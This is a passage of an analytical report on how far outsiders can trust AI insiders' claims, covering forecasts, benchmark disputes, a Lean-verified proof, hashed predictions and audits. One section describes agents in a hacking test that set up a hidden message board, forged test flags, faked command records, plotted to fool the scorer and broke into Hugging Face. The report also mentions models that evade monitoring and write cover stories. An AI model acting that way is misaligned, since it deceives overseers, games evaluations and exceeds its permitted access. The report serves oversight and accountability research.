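Coxon falls somewhere between the two. He had resigned, so he had less to lose than a colleague who stayed, and he wanted the public to be alarmed. But he still owned OpenAI shares, and leaving a company does not normally end an employee's duty to keep its secrets. If an outsider thinks there was a 20 per cent chance that he knew of an alarming unpublished result, and a 30 per cent chance that he would have at least outlined it if he did, then his not outlining one should lower her first estimate to about 15 per cent.

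## How earlier claims of inside knowledge turned out

Outsiders could not check what Coxon knew when he resigned, but they can now check many older claims by insiders. Companies have released the models in question, independent researchers have tested them, and the dates of some forecasts have passed. If insiders were usually right, outsiders should take the next warning more seriously. In December 2024 three computer scientists reviewed the record and concluded that outsiders should stop deferring to insiders about the future of AI.

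### The case against deferring to insiders

Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* on 18 December 2024, after the industry's mood had changed abruptly. For years company leaders had said that scaling, or training larger models on more data, would keep producing better ones. Then The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported in quick succession that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and probably the best-known champion of scaling, told Reuters that everyone was "looking for the next thing". Much of the industry put its hopes in inference scaling, which means letting a model do more computation before it answers.

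Narayanan and colleagues thought there was very little new information behind this change. They took it as a sign that insiders had been guessing like everybody else, and gave four reasons not to defer to them:

- Insiders know how unreleased models perform, but this puts them at most a few months ahead, because many companies are close to the state of the art and some publish their models. A few months matter little in a three-year forecast.
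- Industry leaders have a poor forecasting record, as their optimism about self-driving cars showed. Technical expertise doesn't help much, because most AI forecasts are crude extrapolations of trends, and business and social factors matter at least as much as technology.
- Insiders had long hinted that outsiders would agree with them if they knew what insiders knew. When whistleblowers came forward, they turned out to be relying mostly on the same speculation as everyone else.
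- Insiders have a commercial interest in what people believe. Sutskever had a reason to talk up scaling while OpenAI was raising money. He had a reason to talk it down once he ran a start-up with much less to spend.

A footnote makes an exception for company processes. Whistleblowers had revealed new facts about how OpenAI handled safety, but not about how safe its models were. Nobody could have learned from published research, for example, about the exit agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign.

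The essay also gives an example of what outsiders didn't know. Narayanan and colleagues accepted that several companies had trained larger models without releasing them, but could only list possible explanations. The training runs might have failed for technical reasons, the models might have been too disappointing to release, or the developers might still have been trying to improve them. The reason was important to the essay's question, and the people who trained those models must have had a much better idea of what it was.

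### What later events did to the argument

Two days after the essay appeared, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. The company had let the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation test a preview version on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives a score of 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent earlier that year.

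Narayanan and colleagues had written that it remained to be seen whether generating millions of tokens would help with any real-world problem. o3 solved 12 more puzzles out of 100 in its more expensive setting, where it generated about 57 million tokens per puzzle, than in the cheaper one, where it generated about 335,000. This did not fully answer the question, because puzzles are not real-world problems. But someone at OpenAI could already have known of such results while the essay's readers were wondering whether progress had stalled.

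The o3 announcement fit the essay's prediction that inference scaling would bring rapid gains in the short term. But the essay had also suggested that reasoning models let companies save face after their trouble with scaling. After o3, it seemed more likely that insiders were enthusiastic because they had seen good results.

The claim that insiders are at most a few months ahead has a mixed record. It understated the lead for two important models of the time, since GPT-4 existed for about seven months before its release and the work behind o1, o3's predecessor, for at least ten. A short lead can also matter in a long forecast if it shows insiders where the field is about to go, as the RLSlow results showed Pachocki more than a year before most outsiders saw a reasoning model.

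Insiders' poor forecasting record is a reason not to defer to them only if outsiders have done better, and many have not. The journalist Garrison Lovely predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of models would disappoint. Shortly after o3 was announced, he wrote in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, published in his newsletter Obsolete, that he now thought he had been wrong. He noted that the day after the announcement, several leading newspapers and magazines still had headlines suggesting that AI progress was slowing. Part of the evidence for his new view was a study of AI in materials science that MIT later said should be withdrawn from public discourse.

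Outsiders made a similar mistake in 2025. After OpenAI released GPT-5, Wilkins reported in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI* that progress seemed to have slowed to a crawl. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, was among those who thought so. Within about a year, Anthropic was holding back a model because of its hacking ability, and another OpenAI model had nearly solved a newer version of ARC-AGI. Narayanan and colleagues suggested systematically studying every prediction that prominent insiders had made in the previous ten years. The study would also have to include outsiders' predictions to settle whether to defer to insiders.

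Their point about whistleblowers still fits some of the people who have spoken out since. One researcher described in Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) left Anthropic in February 2026 partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves". Coxon pointed to behaviour and break-ins that the public already knew about. But unreleased models did have safety problems that outsiders could not have guessed from published work, such as the failures of OpenAI's long-running model during internal use. Hugging Face and OpenAI, rather than whistleblowers, disclosed the most important of these problems. If the cover stories that Mills's sources described are real, they are also new facts about the models themselves, so the point fits 2024 better than 2026.

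Commercial motives explain only some of what insiders say. In August 2026, while preparing a share sale, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out that the model's hacking ability had reached the "critical" level in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that Altman told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". A company might hope that a "critical" rating makes its model sound powerful, but it has less commercial reason to disclose misalignment, which is a defect.

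Altman has also denied rumours that flattered OpenAI. In January 2025, people on X were claiming that the company had secretly built artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI about as capable as people at most kinds of intellectual work. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he dismissed this as hype. He may just have wanted to avoid disappointing people at the next launch, but his denial is still evidence against assuming that OpenAI's chief executive will always encourage excitement.

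### Shlegeris's estimate of the insiders' lead

In May 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated how much of an advantage insiders get from private information. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* compares the private information an employee normally gets at a leading AI company with a crystal ball that would tell him everything he would otherwise know *n* months later. He estimated the *n* at which both would teach him equally useful things about making AI go well. His median guess was 2.5 months, and the AI company employees he asked typically gave similar answers.

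The figure depends on what contacts the outsider has. Shlegeris already hears rumours and talks to company researchers all the time, so a journalist or official without those contacts would presumably need a crystal ball that sees further. He also left out the other benefits of a job there, such as using the newest models for research. He thought that a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between an outside researcher like him and the company's chief executive, but still has to rely on gossip to learn about competitors.

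He considered three kinds of information to reach the estimate. He thought the most important was how companies train current models to behave safely, including what goes wrong and how they fix it. For example, the public knows very little about how the leading companies do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Staff also see how their colleagues react to signs of misalignment. He disagreed with Narayanan and colleagues, who thought people especially overestimated what companies privately know about safety. Some employees he had talked to had moderately changed their views on misalignment because of what they learned inside, while others said the private information made no great difference.

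OpenAI's staff knew what GPT-4 and o1 could do long before the public did, but competition has since pushed companies to release models soon after finishing them. Insiders have also been surprised. The public response to ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who built it, and DeepSeek's V3 was much better than most employees of American AI companies had expected.

Shlegeris considered secret algorithms the least important. He doubted that companies had many big technical secrets, because models that anyone can download were not far behind the best private ones. But staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had known the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data, before Google DeepMind published them. OpenAI's staff also had early private evidence for slower progress, having learned that reinforcement learning on long,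 multi-step tasks would not by itself bring massive gains.

An average lead of 2.5 months can include much longer leads on particular results. The AI Futures Project's estimate of three to nine months, for example, was for the time between a capability first existing and its announcement, while Shlegeris was weighing everything an employee learns, including many things that were of little use to him or that he would soon hear about anyway.

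He expected insiders' lead over outsiders to shrink at first and then perhaps grow. If one company used AI to speed up its research and pulled well ahead of its competitors, it would have less reason to release its best models. Two months would also bring far more progress by then, so outsiders could fall further behind even if the delay stayed the same.

Within three months there was a sign of this at Anthropic. Its August risk report described "Model 2", which staff were using heavily for coding and other work but which the company had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, though the improvement was smaller than the jump to Mythos. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. It also wrote that it was less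 confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. Staff could notice that Model 2 was better at their work, but the company had no good test score to give outsiders.

Mills's sources described much stronger models in November, which does not contradict Shlegeris, since models can improve a lot in 2.5 months when progress is fast. But he had assumed that competition would push companies to release models quickly until one felt safely ahead, whereas her sources described two competitors held back by safety problems. If both keep their future models for internal use, outsiders could wait much longer than 2.5 months to learn what staff already know. If his figure still held in November, a well-connected outsider should know most of what staff knew then by early February 2027.

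### GPT-4 and the first impressions of it

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released the model in March 2023, after months of testing and adjustment. Between those dates, people who had seen GPT-4 talked about it, but most of the talk came from people who hadn't.

In December 2022 Marcus wrote in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4* that several people he knew had tried the model and all were impressed. He could not check their impressions, but he believed them and guaranteed that "minds will be blown". But he also predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up, make stupid errors that were hard to foresee, and fall short of general intelligence. He based these predictions on the failures of earlier models and on rumours that the new one had much the same design. When OpenAI released GPT-4 three months later, both the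 early users' impressions and his main warnings proved right.

Other outsiders did worse. One popular Twitter post said that GPT-4 had 100 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Altman called the figure "complete bullshit", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*. *gpt-4 prediction: it won't be very useful* made a pessimistic prediction that looks wrong now, but it also argued that a model's apparent abilities depend heavily on the task and even on the wording of the question. That is a good reason to be careful with the impressions of a few early users.

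In January 2023, when OpenAI had had the finished GPT-4 for about five months, Altman said that people who expected AGI were "begging to be disappointed and they will be" (Fortune, 2023). He was right about AGI, but anyone who took him to mean that GPT-4 would be a minor improvement was misled.

### The Q* rumours and o1

In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then agreed to his return, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. People familiar with the matter connected the warning to a project called Q*, which could solve some school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and OpenAI published no results, so outsiders could not check any of this.

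In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Shlegeris treats Q* as an early stage of the same work and puts the period of secrecy at ten months. Pachocki's account suggests that the first results on reasoning models came a few months earlier still. After the release, outsiders could run their own tests. ARC Prize found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did better than GPT-4o on its public puzzles.

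The improvement was uneven. Narayanan and colleagues collected the early evidence and found large gains in mathematics, physics and law-school admission tests, but little or none in English or writing. On their own test, in which AI agents try to reproduce the results of research papers, o1-mini scored 24 per cent and an ordinary model from Anthropic scored 38 per cent.

The report that a program could do school mathematics sounded trivial to many people at the time. The researchers had apparently seen that the method behind it would keep improving, and they were right about that. But o1's release could neither confirm nor rule out their fear for humanity.

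### o3's score on FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported that the model had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems assembled by the research institute Epoch AI. Earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders could not run o3 because OpenAI at first offered access only to researchers who would help test its safety, as Willison recorded during the announcement. They also could not see most of the problems, which were unpublished.

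A month later it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. It had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement, so many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the material. None of this showed that the score was wrong, but OpenAI had the answers, and outsiders had to trust that it had not used them.

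In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, which scored about 10 per cent when Epoch AI tested it. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, pointed out that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version in December and that the set of problems had changed since. Epoch AI had offered similar explanations when its score for a smaller model, o3-mini, was lower than OpenAI's. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI as suggesting that OpenAI might have used more computation or a more powerful scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and organise its attempts. Epoch AI added that it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

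The ARC-AGI results support the idea that the two versions of o3 were very different. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the released model 41 per cent at its low reasoning setting and 53 per cent at medium, compared with 76 and 88 per cent for the December preview. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model with less computation available. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that it was also smaller. OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but said it had not trained the released model directly on any.

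The 25 per cent may therefore have been a true report of what one model did on one occasion, but it was a badly misleading description of the o3 that people could use four months later. ARC Prize had tested the preview itself, so the December scores it reported were not in doubt. Whether the FrontierMath score was real is still an open question, because OpenAI never released the preview for others to test.

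The benchmark itself also had errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version, the hardest part of which is *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It had corrected 135 problems across the whole benchmark and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the total. Mistakes in an answer key usually cause correct answers to be marked wrong, so both o3 scores may have been too low. Outsiders did not learn the extent of the errors until 18 months after one of those scores made headlines.

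### Claude Mythos Preview

The public first heard of Anthropic's Mythos model through a leak. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) found a draft announcement in which Anthropic warned of models that could exploit software flaws in ways that would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model. On 7 April it announced Mythos Preview and gave more than 40 organisations access, but did not release it to the public.

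In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, then released it within the year. The Decoder quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who thought at the time that the staged release was not particularly useful because others could easily replicate the work. Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI, later helped found Anthropic.

Outsiders could check much more this time. OpenBSD's maintainers could examine the flaw that Mythos Preview found in their software, and organisations with access could try the model on their own code. Shlegeris estimates that Anthropic also published its evaluation results within about a month of starting to use the model internally. The UK AI Security Institute later tested a stronger version, Mythos 5, and the results were consistent with the warning, but they cannot show exactly how capable the preview was.

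Logan Graham's forecast that rivals would catch up in six to 18 months, or October 2026 at the earliest, was less accurate. In June, Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in The Information that OpenAI would release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, and officials judged that model similar to Anthropic's newest ones. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, just under five months after the forecast, and rated its hacking ability as "critical". It initially limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, so the public release arguably did not quite match Mythos. Even so, Graham's range was probably too long.

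Outsiders might have spotted the error in Graham's forecast, because the Axios article that reported it, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), also mentioned that OpenAI and other companies were already working on models with similar capabilities. An organisation that relied on his forecast and planned to fix its software by October would have been late.

### GPT-6 Astra's scores

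On the day it released Astra, OpenAI reported that the model had scored 99.99 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of ARC Prize's benchmark. The draft announcement it had sent to journalists gave 98.6 per cent. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of the announcement and found that competitors' scores had changed too. On one test, the score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8 per cent to 78 per cent in less than three hours, and was 83 per cent the next day. OpenAI replied that it always verifies results before publication and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal.

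ARC Prize did its own assessment of Astra and scored it at 99.9 per cent with a particularly powerful set-up, which supported OpenAI's headline figure almost immediately. The comparison with Fable 5.1 was much less stable, and a reader who looked at the page only once could not have known that.

Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said people might eventually see Astra as the start of AGI. No benchmark can settle that, partly because people disagree about what AGI means. The same article describes Astra as better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, which is closer to what Mills's sources worried about two months later.

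### How each kind of claim did

The table sorts the main claims into observations, capability summaries and forecasts.

| Claim | Kind | What emerged | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q* could solve school mathematics problems | Observation | Plausible in view of o1, but OpenAI published no results | 10 months |
| The o3 preview solved over 25% of FrontierMath | Observation | Nobody outside could repeat the test on that model | Still open |
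| Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD | Observation | The software's maintainers could check it | Days or weeks |
| Astra scored 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3 | Observation | An outside test gave 99.9% | About a day |
| GPT-4 was impressive | Capability | Right | 3 months |
| o3 was far better than earlier models at hard mathematics | Capability | Right, but by much less in the released model | 4 months |
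| GPT-4 would disappoint people who expected AGI | Forecast | Right | 2 months |
| The work behind Q* could threaten humanity | Forecast | Nobody can say yet | Still open |
| Rivals would match Mythos Preview in 6 to 18 months | Forecast | Probably too slow | Under 5 months |

None of the observations has turned out to be false, although outsiders could never fully check two of them. The capability summaries were right about the direction of progress, but o3's announced score was more than twice the released model's. The forecasts are harder to judge. Altman's was easy to get right, since few experts expected GPT-4 to be AGI, and Graham's made the danger seem further away than it was.

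This fits the earlier argument that insiders have their largest advantage when describing what a model did. But the evidence is limited, and one fabricated test result would change the first group from no known failures in four to one in five.

### Why remembered cases mislead

These nine claims are also far from a random sample, because they are about famous models, most of which were eventually released in some form. If a researcher told friends in 2022 that a project would change everything and the company then cancelled it, outsiders probably never heard about the claim. The larger models that companies trained but did not release in 2024 may have inspired many such claims.

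People may misjudge insiders' record because they remember some claims better than others. Suppose insiders made 50 striking claims and 30 were true. If people remember 90 per cent of the true claims, because a famous product followed, but only 30 per cent of the false ones, they will remember 27 true claims and 6 false ones. Insiders will seem to have been right 82 per cent of the time, when the real figure was 60 per cent. Failures can also be easier to remember than successes. The FrontierMath affair is memorable because something went wrong, and few people would write an article about a company whose reported score turned out to be accurate.

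The claims that outsiders can check also differ from those they can't. Companies publish benchmark scores when they expect them to impress people, and proofs and software flaws are checkable by nature. An employee's impression that a model is hiding its reasoning may never be tested publicly, particularly if the company doesn't release the model. A good record on benchmark scores therefore only weakly supports what Mills's sources said about cover stories.

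A fairer count would start from a list of claims that someone recorded before knowing how they turned out. The list could include every dated statement that employees of the leading companies made about unreleased models over one year, and researchers would later try to check each one. They would have to count the claims that nobody could check, because leaving them out would make insiders' record look more certain than it is.

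## Ways for outsiders to check private evidence

It takes years to see how insiders' recorded claims turn out, and an outsider who hears a warning today may need to act sooner. Several methods let her check some private evidence in the meantime. They differ mainly in how much she must still take on trust, from almost nothing with a mathematical proof to a great deal with an audit she never reads.

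### Results that anyone can verify

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

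Nobody could have read it all, but within a day volunteers had certified that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks, each of which rules out a different way for such a file to mislead people:

1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
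2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a similar, easier one. Two independent tools compared the two and found that they matched.
4. Every step has to be valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The last check matters more than it used to. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had recently become very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers, and that some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. He had never seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The volunteers used it to check Alpöge's file.

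An outsider who distrusts the volunteers can repeat their work. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, published the scripts for his own check at the University of Waterloo. He confirmed, among other things, that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not added an extra assumption. Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, but the result does not depend on Claude's opinion because the checkers are fixed programs that give the same answer whoever runs them.

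Outsiders can therefore be sure that Alpöge and Claude together proved the hypothesis. They can be less sure how much each contributed, because a Lean check doesn't show who found the proof. The file's length suggests that Claude contributed a great deal. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thought the file was probably longer than all the Lean code that people had ever written. But Torres (2026), in a roundup of reactions titled *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine journalist who contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Outsiders cannot tell from the file whether Claude would have succeeded with a less gifted partner, or how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

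It is harder still to say what the proof implies about danger. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky said that people had named the hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other mathematical result. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which is too weak for a bomb but shows that the process works. He thought the methods behind the proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.

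Outsiders can assess this argument without any private evidence. Its weakest point is probably the move from mathematics to AI research. Lean accepts or rejects each step of a proof immediately, while an AI experiment can take weeks and give an ambiguous result. Even if Yudkowsky is right about that move, the proof doesn't show how honest the model is. Honesty is also much harder to check than a proof, so the same methods might improve a model's abilities much faster than its honesty.

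The months before the proof show that people can also underuse evidence they are able to check. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis is a claim about the zeros of a certain function. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros obey it, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 per cent, with a proof that a computer could check. Just before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a full proof in about 2035, though Mowshowitz notes that many of them rarely update their forecasts. Anthropic also wrote in August that it did not expect the techniques Claude had used to lead to a full proof.

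Few of the claims that worry insiders can be checked like this. One success shows that a model can do something, but no single output can show that it never misleads its monitors. Unlike a proof, a transcript of a model writing a cover story can't be verified just by reading it, because anyone could have typed it. Readers have to trust somebody to tell them where it came from.

### Predictions sealed in advance

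An insider who can't reveal her evidence can still make a prediction from it and prove later that she made it. Scientists once used anagrams for this. In 1610 Galileo sent other astronomers a scrambled Latin sentence saying that he had seen the highest planet, Saturn, to be triple. Its rings looked like two companions through his telescope. The anagram protected his claim to the discovery while he kept observing. But an anagram is weak proof of what its author meant if it can be solved in more than one way. Johannes Kepler rearranged Galileo's letters into a greeting to the twin children of Mars, and concluded that Galileo had found two Martian moons.

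A cryptographic hash does the same job without this flaw. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters. The common function SHA-256 produces 64 characters, and changing one comma in the text produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text, or to find two texts with the same string. An insider could use it as follows:

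1. She writes a precise prediction, such as "By 1 June 2027 the company will report that a model copied itself to an outside server", and adds a long random number.
2. She computes the hash and publishes it somewhere that records the date.
3. After 1 June she publishes the sentence and the number. Anyone can compute the hash again and see that it matches.

The random number stops people from guessing. Without it, a colleague could hash a few thousand likely sentences and see whether one matched.

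A match proves that the prediction existed on the earlier date and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the author had private evidence, though a run of accurate and surprising predictions would suggest that she did. Her contract still binds her, so she may have to wait to reveal the prediction until the company has announced the event.

The main weakness of publishing hashed predictions is that the insider can choose which ones to reveal. Suppose she knows nothing and publishes the hashes of 20 unrelated predictions, each with a 10 per cent chance of coming true by luck. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. She can then reveal one that came true and never mention the rest. For a yes-or-no question, she can guarantee a correct prediction by publishing two hashes, one for each answer.

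If an insider numbers her hashes and promises to open all of them by a certain date, outsiders can tell whether she has opened them all and treat any unopened ones as wrong. This fails if she publishes other series under other names, which is easy for an anonymous source. A journalist who knows who she is could confirm that she has only one series, but then outsiders have to trust the journalist.

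### Investigators with access

When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could see from its own systems what the models did, but their reasoning was in OpenAI's logs. Outsiders could not have used hashes and proofs to learn why the models attacked. OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders read many of those logs: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August.

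METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

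The attack grew out of a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some of those with impossible tasks found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board.

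Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for it, so they began a joint effort to fool the scorer. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain faked records of commands, although the ones METR found were small experiments. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts, so the agents could have just submitted the flags.

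The investigators checked for themselves whether OpenAI had given them the relevant transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI added a much larger set, found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. From this they estimated that agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

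Outsiders still have to take much on trust. OpenAI chose the period investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR therefore could not say whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. METR also could not run new tests on the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers had no access to it. OpenAI could remove any unpublished information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the chains of thought, although METR's private version had over 100. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

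METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that it had worried a harsh report would discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said this had influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

The investigators could not read most of the evidence themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had been running on. They caught it making several mistakes, such as missing a large part of the data for a chart, and it sometimes described the attackers' conduct too charitably. They found no case of it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed.

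The logs themselves may not have been intact. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages in any important way but could not rule it out. If a company published a hash of its logs every hour, somewhere its models could not reach, investigators could later detect any change to the hashed logs. The hashes would not reveal whether an agent had faked a record before the company hashed it.

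A commenter on the report's LessWrong page, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, thought OpenAI was getting credit for an independent investigation after demanding very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when investigating American plane crashes, required by law if necessary. METR has also asked for more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work, which could take weeks or months.

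Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, in her personal opinion, the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". She is a much better authority than most people on what the agents did, because she read their reasoning. But spending six days with the logs of one incident helps only a little in forecasting whether another warning will come.

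### Reports to government and outside audits

METR could investigate only because OpenAI agreed, but California's SB 53 makes some reporting compulsory for companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of whether their internal use of their own models could cause a catastrophe. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing.

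The duty to provide a quarterly summary is unusual because it covers models that a company never releases. SB 53 also requires companies to publish a report on a new model, including a summary of its risk assessments, but only when they make the model available to others. If a company keeps its best model for its own staff, the quarterly summary may be the only regular account of it that outsiders receive.

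The office receives the company's summary without the underlying logs or access to the model, so it has little way to tell what the company left out. A false summary is risky because the state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation and the law protects employees who report one, but a summary can be vague without being false. The public cannot request the summary under the state's records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but it will combine the details so that readers cannot identify the companies.

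Outside audits could check more of this evidence. On 29 September 2026, several AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. How much an auditor can inspect and publish will depend on those standards and on its contract.

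| Method | Who sees the evidence | How often | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Anyone | Whenever someone releases one | Everything needed to check it |
| Hashed prediction | Only its author, until she opens it | Whenever she chooses | The prediction, if she opens it |
| METR's investigation | Three investigators, using records from OpenAI | Once | A report that OpenAI could redact |
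| SB 53 summaries on internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services (summary only) | Every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Nothing automatically |
| SB 53 incident reports | The same office | Within 15 days of discovering an incident | Combined, anonymous information once a year |
| Audits under the White House accord | An auditor that the company hires | Depends on the standards and the contract | Depends on the standards and the contract |

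With an audit, outsiders have to decide whether to trust the auditor rather than the company. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company cannot contain its model. A good auditor would detect the problem 80 per cent of the time, and would wrongly report one 5 per cent of the time if there were none. A clean report is then 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, times as likely if the problem exists as if it doesn't, so it lowers the outsider's estimate from 20 to 5 per cent.

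If there is an even chance that the auditor would pass anybody to keep its client, a clean report lowers the outsider's credence that there is a problem only to 13 per cent. A clean report from a completely independent auditor leaves her at 14 per cent if the auditor sees so few records that it would detect the problem only 40 per cent of the time. The result is the same if the auditor sees every record but lacks the competence to understand half of them.

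A bad report from an auditor who may be protecting its client raises her credence to 80 per cent, just as one from a fully trusted auditor would. The auditor she doubts is half as likely to report a problem, whether or not the problem is real, so the likelihood ratio stays at 0.80 / 0.05, or 16. She only benefits from this if she gets to read the report.

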